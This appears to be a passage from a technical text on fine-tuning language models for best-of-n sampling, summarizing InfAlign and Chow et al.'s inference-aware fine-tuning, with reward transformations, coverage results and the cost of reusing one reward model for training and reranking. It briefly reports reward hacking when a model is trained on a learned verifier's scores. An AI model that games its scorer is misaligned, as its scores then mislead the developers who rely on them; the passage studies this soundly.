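In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) maximize the rate at which best-of-n from the trained model beats best-of-n from the original model, minus a KL penalty. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem if the developer transforms the reward appropriately. Their method replaces each score with its percentile u, estimated from 100 answers per prompt, and for best-of-4 uses $e^{10u}$ as the reward. Moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top is then worth about 1.75 times as much as moving it from the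 50th to the 90th, which makes sense because a mediocre answer rarely wins among four.

Best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than with the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. A larger reward model, separate from the one used in training, judged the answers. It agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so the gains probably don't come only from the training scorer's mistakes, though the two models may share some. The method can also train a model to resist an attacker who draws n answers and uses the worst. With a reward that heavily penalizes low percentiles, the model did up to 5% better against this attack.

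That objective directly favors only high scores, not variety. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested both possibilities on Gemma 2B, a small open model. They trained the model to maximize the true reward of whichever answer the scorer picked. With a learned verifier as the scorer during training, best-of-32 accuracy on MATH rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%. Coverage hardly changed, so the model had mostly learned to write more correct answers that this verifier would recognize and fewer wrong ones that would fool it.

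With true correctness as the scorer during training, the model instead learned to produce more varied candidates. Coverage at 32 draws rose from 60% to 67% on MATH, and a related version raised coverage at 16 draws on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval figure to 59.8%. The difference comes from which successes count. If the model fails a problem with probability p on each draw, the version that learns only from correct answers gives each of them the weight

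$$\frac{N p^{N-1}(1-p)}{1-p^N}.$$

For N = 32, the weight is 0.85 if the model solves the problem 1% of the time and 0.13 if it solves it 10% of the time. At 50% it is almost zero, because 32 draws would nearly always include a correct answer. Training therefore concentrates on problems where another approach could make a difference. But the extra coverage helps most when a reliable test is available. When the learned verifier chose the answers, these models did better than the original but much worse than the one trained with that verifier.

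### Using the training scorer again

In the successful version, the verifier only chose the answer and the reward came from true correctness, so that result doesn't support using one scorer for both training and selection. When Chow and colleagues trained the model by ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores, it did poorly, which they attribute to reward hacking.

If the same imperfect reward model is used for training and then for reranking answers, its errors count twice. Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{\beta\hat r}$. Soft best-of-n at strength γ with many draws adds another factor of $e^{\gamma\hat r}$, so the total strength is β + γ. Suppose both are 2 and the reward model overrates an answer by one point. The error multiplies that answer's odds against a correctly scored one by about 55. If a second scorer without that error does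 the reranking, the factor is only about 7.4.

A second scorer helps much less when the scorers' errors are just random noise. In the earlier model where noise and quality vary equally, training that copies best-of-10 followed by another best-of-10 gives a true reward of 1.8 with one scorer and 1.9 with two independent ones. A second scorer therefore helps most when the first makes consistent mistakes that the second doesn't share.

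An operator who can't get an independent scorer can still measure the effect of reusing the old one by testing again for the best n after every round of training, using the current model's answers and fresh judgments of their true quality. In the one-in-1,000 example, an operator who repeated the test after the second round would choose n = 1, while one who relied on the original test would still use about 70.
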